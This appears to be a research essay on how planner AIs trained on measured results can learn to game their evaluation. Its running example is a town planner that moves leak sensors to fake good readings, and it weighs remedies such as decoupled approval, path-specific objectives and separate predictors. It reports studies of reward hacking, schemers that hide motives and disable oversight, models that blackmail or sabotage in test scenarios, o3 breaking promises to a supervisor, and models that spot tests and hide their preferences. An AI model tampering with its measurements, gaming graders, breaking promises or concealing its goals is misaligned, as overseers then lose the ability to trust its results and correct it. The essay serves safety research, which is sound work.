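The approval scores came from a network trained beforehand on secure rewards, and they included no penalty for tampering. So decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent with nothing to gain from it. However, most of the reduction came from training on approval one step at a time. Agents trained on ordinary approval tampered when they happened to pass the blocks, but didn't seek the blocks out. The detector failed because the agent learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. These results are averages over two training runs per method,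 in one task.

Decoupling may matter more for an open agency than those figures suggest. Uesato and colleagues note that a single action may be enough to tamper when the action is a high-level instruction, and the town's planner writes whole plans. A simpler remedy is for the evaluator to score each plan before anyone carries it out, so that carrying it out can't corrupt its score. Uesato and colleagues considered this impractical for an agent that has to wait for a person at every step, but a town can easily wait a week before digging up a street.

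Decoupling lets the evaluator score plans later, with recent results in front of it, but the proof then assumes that the executed plan shifts all scores equally. Uesato and colleagues say this assumption is too strong for many real settings because some actions are "self-aggrandizing", meaning they raise the score only for queries about the same action. The sensor plan could easily be one, if the evaluator sees its excellent readings and decides that moving sensors is a good idea. Suppose the bonus of 0.5 applies only when the paper plan also moves the sensors. The sensor plan's average score is then 0.5 plus half its share of proposals, so it overtakes the persuasive plan only if it already makes up more than 80% of them. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method may still work when such actions are rare.

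They also assume accurate approval, which decoupling makes harder to achieve because the evaluator has to imagine the effects of a plan that nobody will carry out.

### Counting only some of a plan's effects

Another approach rewards results but ignores any part of them that came about in the wrong way. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) first divides the world into two parts. The "delicate" part is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, like a person's political beliefs or the equipment that measures success. The rest is safe to optimize. Farquhar was later the first author of the MONA paper, which uses the same kind of causal diagram.

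Their score for a plan is the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default, such as doing nothing:

$$\text{score}(p)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(S_p,\;Z_{\text{default}})\,\big]$$

Here Z is the delicate part and S is everything else. In a simulation, the plan affects S but not Z. The plan therefore can't affect the reward through Z, so the planner has no incentive to control Z.

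If the town treats the position of its sensors as delicate, it scores each plan by what the sensors would have shown in their original positions. The sound repair gets 0.7 and the persuasive plan 0.3, as before. The sensor plan gets 0.1, because unmoved sensors would have kept reporting the leaks. These scores equal the true values, and after five rounds the sound repair makes up almost 99% of proposals.

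This is the first correction in which the sound repair wins without a ban, but the town can't observe the score it needs. After the crews move a sensor, nobody can read what it would have shown in its old position. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that experiments alone can't identify such scores, except for effects within a single step. The developers need a simulation or further assumptions. They can simulate the delicate part under a trusted default policy, use a rule for how that part usually changes, or hold it at its starting value.

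The method removes the agent's reason to change the delicate part but doesn't give it a reason to leave that part alone. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person whom it can push into the river blocks the short path. An agent with ordinary training pushes the person and collects 10 points, while one trained on the path-specific score walks the long way round for 1 point. But if the person falls in by accident, the second agent takes the short path. Likewise, the town's planner would have no reason to move the sensors, but its score wouldn't drop if a repair happened to crush one.

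Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure but not from fumbling. Their second experiment used the simulated news service from Krueger and colleagues, with readers' interests as the delicate part. When deciding which recommenders to copy, the program calculated each recommender's score as if that recommender hadn't changed readers' interests. This slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because even random recommendations cause some drift in this simulation.

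That experiment applied the correction to selection between systems, so the approach could also partly help developers who keep the planner with the best results, if they compare planners by corrected results instead. The same framework covers decoupled approval, where the feedback mechanism is the delicate part and the default is another draw from the same policy.

The method protects only what the developers think to mark. For example, a planner might propose lowering the water pressure whenever the sensors take readings. The sensors would stay in place but detect fewer leaks, and their readings would count fully toward the planner's score.

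### Training the planner inside a checked model

If the developers need a simulation anyway, they could train the planner entirely inside it. David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed something like this in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In his proposal, AI systems help people build a formal model of the world from scientific data, and people have to understand the model as well as they understand existing science. Other AI systems help stakeholders express what they want in the model's terms. Reinforcement learning then searches for policies that do well in the model. Stakeholders read reports on the proposed policy and on what would happen without it, then decide whether to deploy it.

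So this planner trains on predicted outcomes, while real results go to the systems and people who improve the model. According to davidad, checking a policy against the entire model already rules out tampering with physical sensors, since the model is also the optimizer's only source of information. In the town example, a model that calculates leaks from the condition of the pipes would give the sensor plan 0.1.

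A planner trained in a model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. davidad's defense is to use a large set of possible models and a verified simulator to search for ways the policy could go wrong. If a plan's score is its worst result in any model, one accurate model can be enough to expose a trick. Suppose one of the town's models fails to distinguish sensor readings from leaks and gives the sensor plan 0.95, while an accurate model gives it 0.1. The plan would then score 0.1, although its average is 0.53.

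This caution can also rule out good plans. If a third model predicts that the sound repair will burst an old junction and scores it 0.2, the persuasive plan wins with 0.3. The set of models has to be broad enough to catch tricks but narrow enough that some useful plan still scores well. One commenter who summarized the proposal called this balance its main hope, but added that any system capable of finding such a policy would also put pressure on the weak points of the proof. Another thought the proposal was far too ambitious and wanted to start with much simpler worlds. davidad expected that if one of the main assumptions failed, people would find out before deployment, so the proposal would fail without causing a catastrophe.

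In 2024 davidad called the draft largely outdated and replaced it with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The programme's original goals were to show that AI could work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". Part of the programme was to fund a team to develop the machine learning this would require.

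That part didn't go ahead. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) said it would probably have selected no team, because it now expected many of the necessary AI capabilities to arrive without its help. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, with davidad as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into tools for mathematical modeling and verification, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is funding eight projects on cybersecurity and has dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as supply chains. The programme ends in late 2027.

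ARIA's reasons had to do with the pace of AI progress and with politics, so the change isn't evidence against training planners in a checked model. But it leaves the idea without the large test that seemed to be coming. The new tools could still be useful to an open agency. One tool Ammann wants would check whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model. If the town's model predicted that the pipes would keep leaking and the sensors suddenly stopped reporting leaks, the mismatch would raise an alarm, and the surprisingly good result would lead to an inspection instead of a reward.

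### Letting people find out why a plan worked

The town could do something similar without a formal model. Human reviewers would study the results of each batch of repairs, work out why the successful repairs worked, and revise the evaluator's criteria. The planner would train only on approval under the current criteria.

Such work fits easily into an open agency. Drexler lists reporting and auditing among the roles that people have good reason to keep apart from planning and decision-making. The 2019 report describes AI design systems as stable components that developers upgrade using experience from many applications, with continued monitoring for perverse consequences. How that experience is turned into an upgrade matters a great deal. If a program fits the evaluator to the readings, the sensor plan's approval rises to 0.95. If reviewers investigate and find the sensors in the wrong place,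 they might set the three approvals at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.05. The sound repair then makes up about 99% of proposals after five rounds.

That depends on the reviewers noticing the moved sensors. If they never do, they will probably conclude that the plan works very well, and the result will be no better than with the program. If they notice half the time and approval settles at 0.5, the average of 0.05 and 0.95, the sound repair reaches 83%. It stays ahead of the sensor plan as long as reviewers notice the moved sensors more than about 28% of the time.

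People can do better than this average because they can turn one discovery into a rule. A program that fits scores to readings treats an exposed trick as one data point among hundreds, while a reviewer who understands the trick can ban every plan that moves an instrument used to judge that plan. Si and colleagues did something close to this when they wrote a test to block leaks of future tokens, which was more useful than lowering the scores of the particular ideas that had caused the leaks.

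To find out why the readings improved, reviewers need evidence that the plan hasn't distorted. They could dig up a few pipes, or compare the amount of water leaving the pumping station with the amount recorded by customers' meters. If a large gap remains, the pipes are still leaking. As with any report on results, the town should choose the evidence itself instead of using whatever the plan specifies. If reviewers miss a plan's trick, they will approve similar plans more readily next time.

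The slowness of reviews is partly a safety advantage, because a few new criteria a year, like an occasional choice between planners, give the planner little information about results. But the planner also learns less about which honest repairs work best. Reviewers can only write down patterns they notice, such as a certain joint failing in clay soil.

### Keeping the predictor away from the planner's reward

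A predictor trained on results could learn such patterns and report them to the people who decide, while the planner's reward stays separate. In the 2018 talk, Drexler suggested that planning systems could consult a model that predicts what people would think of an outcome. The model would only predict and have no goals of its own.

Scientist AI, a research program led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is a much more detailed proposal for a predictor of this kind. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty before a system takes a consequential action. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how it should be trained and why it should be safe.

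The main requirement is consequence-invariance. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset, and they don't use the consequences of its answers to reward it, penalize it or choose which version to keep. If a town asks for a forecast of a plan's results and then carries out the plan, the actual result doesn't affect the current training run. It may enter a larger dataset for a later run, but only as one more observation to explain. The predictor can therefore learn from results without training favoring predictions because they led to good results.

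The data also separates facts from claims. Measured values and mathematical proofs count as facts. If a contractor writes that the leaks are fixed, the dataset records only that the contractor wrote this, and the predictor has to estimate whether it is true. This would help with flattering reports. A sensor reading would go in as a fact about what the sensor recorded, and the town could then ask whether the pipes will leak instead of what the sensors will show. To answer well, the predictor needs data that lets it tell the state of the pipes apart from the sensor readings, such as maintenance records showing where each sensor is. Bengio and colleagues specify what this data preparation must achieve but don't provide a finished method.

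Their main theorem limits the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\;\le\;C\times R$$

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training error, and C is how much training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, and C to be small because no training signal favors those answers. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes due to too little data, such as a wrong forecast that the sensor plan will work. It also doesn't cover the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor, such as the town's planner.

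An earlier Scientist AI paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), warns about the second gap. Anyone can turn the predictor into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the observations after each action. Training a planner on the predictor's forecasts would create a slower version of the same loop.

Evaluators can accidentally reward the planner for forecast results if they read the forecasts before scoring plans. Suppose an evaluator's score is a weighted average of its original approval and a forecast of the sensor readings. The persuasive plan ranks first until the forecast's weight exceeds about 38%, when the sensor plan overtakes it. At 40%, the sound repair scores 0.64, the persuasive plan 0.66 and the sensor plan 0.68. What the predictor forecasts matters more than how much the evaluator trusts it, because no weight on the sensor forecast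 puts the sound repair first, while any weight above 43% on a forecast of the pipes' true condition does.

To keep forecasts out of training completely, the evaluator could record the planner's score before opening the forecast, then use the forecast to decide whether to carry out the plan. The planner would train on foresight approval alone, and the forecast would serve only to block bad plans. However, the planner still drifts toward persuasive writing. After five rounds, only 11% of its proposals are sound repairs, so if the town asks for ten plans, the chance that at least one is sound is about 69%, compared with 98% for the untrained planner. A town with a good predictor might do better to leave its planner untrained and use the forecasts to choose among many proposals.

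Researchers also disagree over whether training can produce a predictor that doesn't choose its predictions for their effects. A forecast can make itself true. If the predictor says a repair will fail, the council may cut the repair's budget and cause it to fail. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that a predictor that ignores all effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody currently knows how to make it more likely. Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training as a way to do so. They would have separate software choose between forecasts that would each make themselves true, using explicit rules that people can audit. For the town, the rule might be to give the forecast that assumes full funding.

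The table compares the six designs. For the separate predictor, it assumes that the evaluator scores each plan before seeing the forecast.

| Design | Who or what receives the results | What the planner is rewarded for | Incentive removed | Incentive that remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results divided by approval probability | The planner's training program | Executed results, corrected for the chance of approval | Persuading the evaluator | Moving the sensors | Argument and arithmetic |
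| Decoupled approval | The evaluator, while scoring a different plan | Approval of a plan that stays on paper | Corrupting the scores, if all scores shift equally | Persuasive writing | Proof under strong assumptions; 6% tampering against 18% without decoupling |
| Path-specific objectives | Developers, who build the simulation | Simulated results with the sensors left in place | Scoring well by moving the sensors | Tricks that use anything the developers didn't mark as delicate | Proof and two small simulations |
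| Training in a checked model | People and AI systems that improve the model | Worst-case results across many models | Tampering with real sensors | Exploiting mistakes that all the models share | Proposal; ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the related programme |
| Human review | Reviewers, who revise the criteria | Approval under the revised criteria | Tricks that the reviewers understand | Tricks that they miss, and persuasive writing | Worked example; one similar case in AI research |
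| Separate predictor | The predictor, in later training runs | Approval given before the evaluator sees the forecast | Producing good readings | Persuasive writing | Formal argument about the predictor, not the planner |

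## Does a planner trained on results come to pursue results?

After five rounds of training on sensor readings behind the approval gate, about 62% of the town planner's proposals move the leak sensors. The planner may now be trying to get good readings, but the training records aren't enough to tell. They show only that training rewarded plans for their results. Whether the planner chooses plans because of their results depends on what it would do if it expected different results.

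People use "outcome optimizer" in two senses. In the training sense, it is a planner whose training made plans with better results more likely. In the pursuit sense, it is a planner that picks plans because of the results it expects from them. The calculations for the town so far concern only the training sense.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Suppose the town's planner has learned a habit: whenever a request mentions leaks, it adds a section about relocating sensors. The habit earns high rewards without the planner predicting anything. A second planner works out each time which plan will produce the best reading. If x is a request and D is the collection of requests used in training, the expected reward of either planner is

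$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_p \pi_\theta(p\mid x)\,A(p,x)\,R(p,x)\Big]$$

A planner's reward depends only on the probabilities it gives to plans for requests in D. If the two planners give the same probabilities there, they get the same reward, even if they would answer other requests differently. For example, in a town that measures leaks at the pumping station, the first planner would keep moving street sensors and the second would stop.

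Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something its designers didn't intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right.

A planner can also pursue results that training never rewarded. Language models learn from human writing, and people usually write repair plans because they want something repaired. A planner that learned only by prediction, like the ones in Drexler's essay, might pick up that goal.

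A planner that pursues results wouldn't necessarily be bad, since the town wants one that aims to keep the pipes from leaking. The risk depends on whether it pursues pipes in good condition, good sensor readings, or a high training score. Arguments about one of these goals don't always apply to the others.

### Reward as a shaping force

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. He thought many people misunderstood this when they assumed that a sufficiently capable system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. If a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can, training strengthens its ability to recognize trash and its tendency to pick it up. Training would strengthen thoughts about reward only if the robot already had such thoughts and acted on them.

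Turner accepted that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but pointed out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes but didn't produce animals that aim to pass them on. In the town, the best readings always followed plans with a section on relocating sensors, so a planner that wants good readings and one that likes writing that section would get the same rewards.

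Some theorems guarantee that training ends with the best policy for the reward, but they assume the learner explores every option. Turner compared a learner that leaves some options untried to a person who never tries cocaine and so never learns to seek it, however rewarding it would have been.

Turner did expect trained agents to have goals, and thought they would probably care mainly about things that had accompanied reward in the past, and less about reward itself. For the town's planner, "few reported leaks" is one such thing. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that the planner would pursue its training score, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would pursue sensor readings.

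The essay covers policy-gradient methods, including the updates in the town example, but Turner had not yet analyzed what changes when the learner starts as a language model. This matters because a language model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about them that training can strengthen. Højmark and colleagues report that versions of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training already speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit it.

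### Which motives does training favor?

Even if several motives earn the same reward, training may be more likely to produce some of them than others. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, start from the principle that a motive gains influence when it leads to behavior that causes training to strengthen it. They describe three kinds of motive that meet this condition as well as possible.

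A reward-seeker wants the score itself, or something closely tied to being selected. A schemer wants something else in the long run and gets high scores so that the developers will keep using it. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together earn high scores. The town's planner might move the sensors because it is a reward-seeker and wants a higher score, because it is a schemer and wants to stay in service until it can influence the town's budget, or because it is a kludge that likes monitoring sections and cheap repairs. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, emphasizes that such motives can produce identical behavior in training and very different behavior afterwards. A schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge probably wouldn't pursue a strategy so different from those in its training.

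The best argument for expecting a general motive is that narrow ones fail on unfamiliar tasks. If a planner has no useful habit for a new task but can work out what would score well, training will strengthen whatever makes it act on that knowledge. Over many varied tasks, this favors a motive that works on all of them, much as language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text.

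But Mallen and Shlegeris also think developers may use so few kinds of reward that one narrow motive for each is enough. A kludge of narrow motives is fairly plausible in the town's case, because the town has one evaluator and one set of sensors. If a company trained a planner for thousands of clients, each with different instruments, the planner would be under more pressure to learn the general motive.

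A motive's score in training isn't the only thing that affects whether an AI ends up with it. Training usually stops long before behavior is optimal, and many models never learn a profitable hack because they never try it. Habits from the original training text can survive, and developers may discard a model that behaves badly in tests. The follow-up post adds that the selection model leaves out reflection, meaning what an AI concludes when it thinks about its own goals, which might turn out to be the main influence. The selection model is therefore more useful for listing candidate motives than for estimating their probabilities.

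### Short-sighted training and far-sighted planners

Rewarding a planner based on readings of its results might teach it to pursue those readings, and training it on the evaluator's foresight instead wouldn't necessarily prevent this. Ngo and Shah agreed in their 2020 debate that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, and Shah thought it not particularly likely to do so in a generally intelligent system. Myopic training limits which scores count, but it doesn't limit what the system thinks about.

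Even under MONA, a planner may need to think far ahead to earn approval. For example, an evaluator who asks whether a water main will last twenty years will approve plans by a planner that has thought about those twenty years.

Thinking about the future is different from caring about it, but Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that the first could lead to the second. Predicting a proposal's results helps an AI predict whether an auditor will approve it, because the auditor's expectations are related to what actually happens. The AI's expectations about the future will therefore tend to correlate with its rewards. Training can then reinforce a liking for certain futures even though it never rewards those futures.

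The strength of this effect should depend on the evaluator. When the town's planner proposes its three plans equally often, approval has a correlation of about −0.99 with sensor readings, so approval training would work against a preference for good readings. Approval's correlation with true value is only about 0.05. If the evaluator predicted readings perfectly, approval and readings would have a correlation of 1. Better forecasts make foresight training more useful, and by Byrnes's argument they also make the planner more likely to acquire preferences about whatever the evaluator forecasts.

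Byrnes conceded that training would correct an AI that gave up approval now for something it wanted later. But in ordinary situations, getting approval seldom conflicts with getting what the AI wants later, so training has little to correct. The two might conflict only in a very unfamiliar situation, where a capable AI could succeed on its first attempt, before training could correct it. Byrnes also thought that long, private brainstorming before each proposal would teach an AI to set subgoals, invent strategies and model its auditor, skills that would help it carry out a scheme if it had one.

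Karnofsky thought such failures noticeably less likely than the ones that come from rewarding unintended outcomes. Byrnes granted that training on results might be even worse. He was much less worried about a system that learned almost entirely by imitating human writing, since it would probably pursue human goals by human means. Today's language-model planners begin by imitating text, but the more reinforcement learning developers add, the more Byrnes's argument applies.

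### Is the whole problem already inside the planner?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, raised a broader objection in a 2022 review of alignment plans. Replying to an imagined version of Drexler, he argued that if AI is divided into separate services, either none of them contains the heart of intelligence and the whole arrangement is too weak to matter, or one of them does and that service poses the entire alignment problem.

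An open agency risks the second. Drexler's model allows a very capable system in any role, and a planner that can design something people couldn't design has to understand the world, invent strategies and anticipate obstacles. Soares expects such a system to reach a point where its abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its good behavior doesn't. The usual comparison is to humans, whom evolution shaped to reproduce but who invented birth control. Much of what humans can do also comes from culture instead of genes, and Soares thinks an AI could likewise gain abilities from sources other than its training updates. In that case, it would hardly matter whether those updates had rewarded approval or measured results.

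The objection shows that separating roles doesn't make the planner's motives safe, but the separation can still be useful. A planner with bad motives still has to write a plan that an evaluator approves and someone else can carry out, and it competes with other planners' proposals. How much protection this gives depends on whether the evaluator can understand the plan. An engineer can catch a moved sensor, but might not catch a flaw in a control system that no person could have designed. Soares based his argument on how intelligence might develop, not on experiments, and people who expect abilities to grow more gradually have less reason to accept it.

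### When reward hacking spreads to other behavior

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in production training, which found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tests also changed in other ways. Højmark and colleagues summarize this line of work as showing that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training. If reward merely strengthened separate habits, learning to cheat on the tests would not have changed the model's other behavior.

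They also report that "inoculation prompting" partly prevents the spread. Developers tell the model during training that the behavior they are about to reward is acceptable, so the model isn't breaking its instructions when it hacks. The same hack can then earn the same reward with less harm to the model's other behavior. This fits Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on the thinking it reinforces, though it also shows that the effect needn't be a narrow habit.

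A later experiment found much less spread from cheating to other misbehavior. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They then tested it on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that only cheating could pass them. On one set of these tasks, the rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. Harmful actions in a separate test of AI agents became only slightly more common, and extreme misbehavior stayed near zero.

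The researchers had also taught some copies of the model a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to cheat on coding tasks. Adding questions about the rules to about a quarter of each training step, with rewards for following them, didn't reduce the cheating. But on simple writing tasks with an obvious way to game the score, these copies still cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. So a planner could keep behaving well in conversation while learning to game the readings that determine its reward. These results come from one fairly small model, and Khursheed and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights.

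Good behavior can also generalize to new situations or fail to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied invented scenarios in which a Claude model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of trials.

| Training data | Misbehavior in the scenarios |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of the model declining similar temptations | 15% |
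| Similar scenarios, with responses that explain the ethical reasons | About 3% |
| The same approach with about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data was the least similar to the test, yet the model trained on it did best overall on a separate, broader audit. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. In another experiment, a smaller model was first trained on documents about those principles, and the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

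Giving advice is close to a planner's job, so it is encouraging that good advice carried over to how the model acted. For the town, the results suggest teaching the planner why nobody should move an instrument used to judge their own work, instead of only showing it rejected sensor plans. But the later training in these experiments didn't reward the opposite lesson. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack in environments that encourage it, and Khursheed and colleagues later found roughly that with a different model.

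### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The spread of bad behavior is only indirect evidence about motives. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested more directly whether models act on beliefs about what earns reward. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one behavior and another authority preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then behaves as the grader in its documents prefers, the model's beliefs about the grader are affecting what it does.

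The researchers had to contrast authorities because models infer one authority's preferences from another's. In early trials with a single authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a coding style, concluded that the leadership must favor it too, and adopted it. To check the improved method, the researchers built three models, one meant to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, although the model meant to please users often appeared to favor the grader.

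They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

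In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents, so the large change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely during training to follow the grader's preferences on neutral style choices, while its behavior in conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little.

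Training that rewards hacking seems to increase this sensitivity, but by very different amounts. On one style preference, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack, but only from 2 to 15 points in a version of Kimi K2.5.

These results count against the idea that reinforcement learning only builds habits. They show that some models act on beliefs about what a grader rewards, and Turner thought reward was the kind of result least likely to become a major goal. A schemer that needs high scores would pass the same test, so the results don't show that these models value reward for its own sake. The findings come from a few models, mostly on coding tasks, and the trend in o3 was weaker in some tests than in others.

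None of the experiments in this section tested a planner whose plans went to a separate evaluator and executor. The planner systems described earlier, such as EAGLET and MATCH, have separate executors, but their developers measured performance and didn't investigate what the planners had learned to pursue.

### A test for planners

Højmark and colleagues' method could be adapted to a pipeline by changing the link between plans and results while holding approval fixed. Suppose the town freezes its planner after training on gated readings and makes three copies. The first learns from documents that the town still uses its street sensors. The second learns that official leak counts now come from meters at the pumping station, so moving the street sensors can't change the counts. The third learns that the street sensors remain in use but that the planner's training score now depends on approval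 alone.

The evaluator's standards stay the same in all three sets of documents. If they changed, a planner that pursued only approval might also change its proposals, because it would predict that the evaluator would react to the new meters. The developers also must not train the planner on any results from the new arrangement. With the pumping-station meters, the sensor plan's measured result would fall to 0.1, and enough training on that result would remove even a blind habit.

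If each planner picks the plan that best serves what it has learned to pursue, the example's numbers give these predictions:

| What the planner has learned | Street sensors | Pumping-station meters | Score based on approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of moving sensors | Moves sensors | Moves sensors | Moves sensors |
| To pursue good readings | Moves sensors | Sound repair | Moves sensors |
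| To pursue a high training score | Moves sensors | Sound repair | Persuasive plan |
| To pursue approval | Persuasive plan | Persuasive plan | Persuasive plan |
| To pursue working pipes | Sound repair | Sound repair | Sound repair |

A real planner would probably show a mixture, so developers would compare how often each copy proposes each plan. A habit of writing persuasive plans looks the same as a desire for approval until the evaluator's standards change, so the last two rows would need further tests.

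If Turner is right, the first and third copies should differ little, because only the training score has changed. The first and second could still differ if the planner has come to care about reported leaks. On Mallen and Shlegeris's account, the response should depend on how varied the training was, so a planner trained for one town might keep its habit, while one trained for thousands of clients might adapt.

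Developers could test Byrnes's claim by running the same experiment on a planner trained only on foresight approval. Byrnes would expect a capable one to respond somewhat to changes in results. The response should be clearest when the planner chooses between plans with equal approval, because training discourages it from giving up approval for anything else. Ngo and Shah's shared view implies only that such a planner may be able to foresee results. Developers could check this by asking it to forecast them.

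Putting the new facts in a prompt would be easier than training on documents, but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a stated grader preference as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. Training on documents reduces this problem but may not remove it, and a schemer that recognized the test could hide its preferences. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it, whereas a model that wants to keep its influence should refuse. A well-behaved planner would also refuse, so a refusal wouldn't distinguish the two.

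Soares's objection concerns planners much more capable than any developers could test this way today. On that view, a planner could show no sign of pursuing readings now and still pursue something unintended after becoming much more capable. If so, developers would need to repeat the test as the planner improved, and a good result might stop being informative just when the planner became dangerous.
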